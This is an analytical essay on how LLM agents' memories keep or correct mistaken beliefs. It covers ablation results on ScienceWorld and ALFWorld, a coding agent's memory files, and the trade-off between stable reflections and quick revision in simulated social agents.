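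The table gives results on tasks outside the training set. ScienceWorld scores include partial credit, and ALFWorld scores are success rates. The last two columns give results after a further round of reinforcement learning on recorded attempts and their rewards.

| Added training target | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, after further training | ALFWorld, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
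| None | 45.2 | 92.5% | 42.1 | 92.5% |
| Predict reward | 49.0 | 95.5% | 50.5 | 94.8% |
| Predict what comes next | 44.5 | 91.8% | 46.3 | 92.5% |
| Match the reference memory | 40.9 | 90.3% | 44.6 | 91.0% |
| Limit sensitivity to edits | 48.6 | 94.8% | 49.0 | 94.0% |
| All four | 47.7 | 91.8% | 49.7 | 93.3% |

Predicting reward worked best throughout, and adding the other three targets made the results worse. The gains on ALFWorld are small, since three percentage points are four of the 134 tasks, and the published settings list only one random seed. Matching the reference memory did worst, possibly because of the weakness Li and colleagues found. The embedding of a memory in which a pot is empty may be close to that of a memory in which it is full.

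These scores don't show whether training made wrong claims less persistent. The model that writes the memory shares its trainable parameters with the one that chooses actions, so the agent may just have become better at acting, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. They examined persistence in only one run, which they selected afterwards, from an agent trained without any of the four targets.

In that run, the old memory placed the agent in a bathroom with a metal pot that contained an unknown substance. The latest observation described a kitchen and an empty pot. The model corrected the location but kept the claim that the pot contained something, and the claim remained through several more updates despite further observations that the pot was empty. A later update got the location wrong again. The claim about the pot eventually became vague and then disappeared, but no update included the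 fact that the pot was empty.

A wrong claim can persist even when the prompt also contains evidence against it, as with the mug and the tomato, though one run can't show how common this is. Retrieving the right observations is therefore necessary for correction but may not be enough.

A proper test would count both the wrong claims and the correct, useful ones from the old memory that remain after an update. Choi and colleagues argue for measuring both, because a model could remove every error by erasing everything. In Smallville, a researcher could plant ten false reflections and ten true ones in an agent's stream, add the same number of relevant observations for each, and check which reflections still guide its behaviour a week later.

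### Memory files in a current coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its memory in text files that the user can open and correct. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory. The user writes instructions, such as coding standards or the layout of a project, in files named CLAUDE.md. The model writes its own notes in a separate "auto memory", which is on by default and includes build commands, lessons from debugging and the user's preferences. The model saves information based on whether it would be useful in a later conversation.

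The software loads both at the start of every session, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own notes. Because it loads the notes without a retrieval score, frequent use can't push one ahead of another. But a mistaken note within the limit enters every session, even when it's irrelevant to the task.

Keeping the user's instructions apart from the model's notes labels them by source. The separation is incomplete because the /init command has the model draft a CLAUDE.md file from the code it finds, so the model's inferences can end up in the same file as the user's rules. FreeAcademy's *Memory and Auto-Memory*, a tutorial on the same feature, adds that the automatic notes have types, including one for corrections from the user and another for discoveries about the project. Software could use these types to rank a user's correction above the agent's discovery.

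Correction depends heavily on people. Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules, and advises users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting entries. It also recommends adding an instruction when the model repeats a mistake. Both kinds of file serve only as context, so a user who needs to block an action regardless of what the model decides has to set up a separate program, called a hook.

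This arrangement suits coding better than social life. If a note has the wrong build command, the build fails, and the user or the model can fix the note. A mistaken note about the user's taste may last longer, because it leads to a slightly annoying habit rather than an error message. If Klaus forms a mistaken reflection about Nora, no error message reveals it and no user reads it.

### What correction costs

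Park and colleagues introduced reflections partly so that agents could generalise from experience, and an agent that revises its conclusions after every event loses much of that benefit. Suppose Nora is friendly and is pleasant on 75% of mornings. Klaus goes by whether most of the recent mornings were pleasant. The number of mornings he considers determines how stable his opinion is:

| Mornings considered | Chance that his opinion is wrong on a given day | Chance that it changes the next day | Pleasant mornings needed to reverse a uniformly bad record |
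|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 8% | 3 |
| 15 | 2% | 1% | 8 |

If Klaus relied on only the latest morning, he would change his mind more than twice a week about a neighbour who hadn't changed at all. If he relied on the latest 15 mornings, he would almost always be right about her, but if she had been unfriendly and then changed, he would take at least eight days to notice. The right number of mornings depends on how often people change, which the designer of a simulation may know but the agent doesn't.

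Uddin and colleagues' results point to the same trade-off. In the three-month test, a system called LangMem recalled the most facts that were still true, but it also received the largest penalty for outdated ones, 43.4 points. Its final score of 84.0 was still the highest of the six systems. A system can avoid outdated memories by recalling very little, but it then also misses facts that are still true.

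Some accounts overstate the evidence that reflections give Smallville's agents continuity. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports that without reflection, the agents' behaviour degenerated into repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this because they removed access to reflections only for the interviews. A remedy that removed most reflections would probably make an agent's answers less believable, but nobody has measured how it would affect the agent's behaviour.

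How much revising a conclusion harms an agent's coherence also depends on what the conclusion is about. A character seems incoherent if he abandons a lifelong ambition after one bad afternoon, but reasonable if he changes his mind about a neighbour after a friendly chat. Isabella, who took on other people's interests within two days, needed more stable goals. A designer could therefore keep an agent's assigned goals in every prompt, as Gao and colleagues did, and apply expiry dates or stricter evidence rules only to its opinions of others.

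None of the changes to memory can supply observations that the agent never makes. While Klaus avoids Nora, even a perfect search of his memory may find no evidence against his opinion of her. The software could instead leave that opinion in place and have him greet her once a week. This would give him about four chances a month to find out if he is wrong about her, though the greetings would be awkward if he is right.
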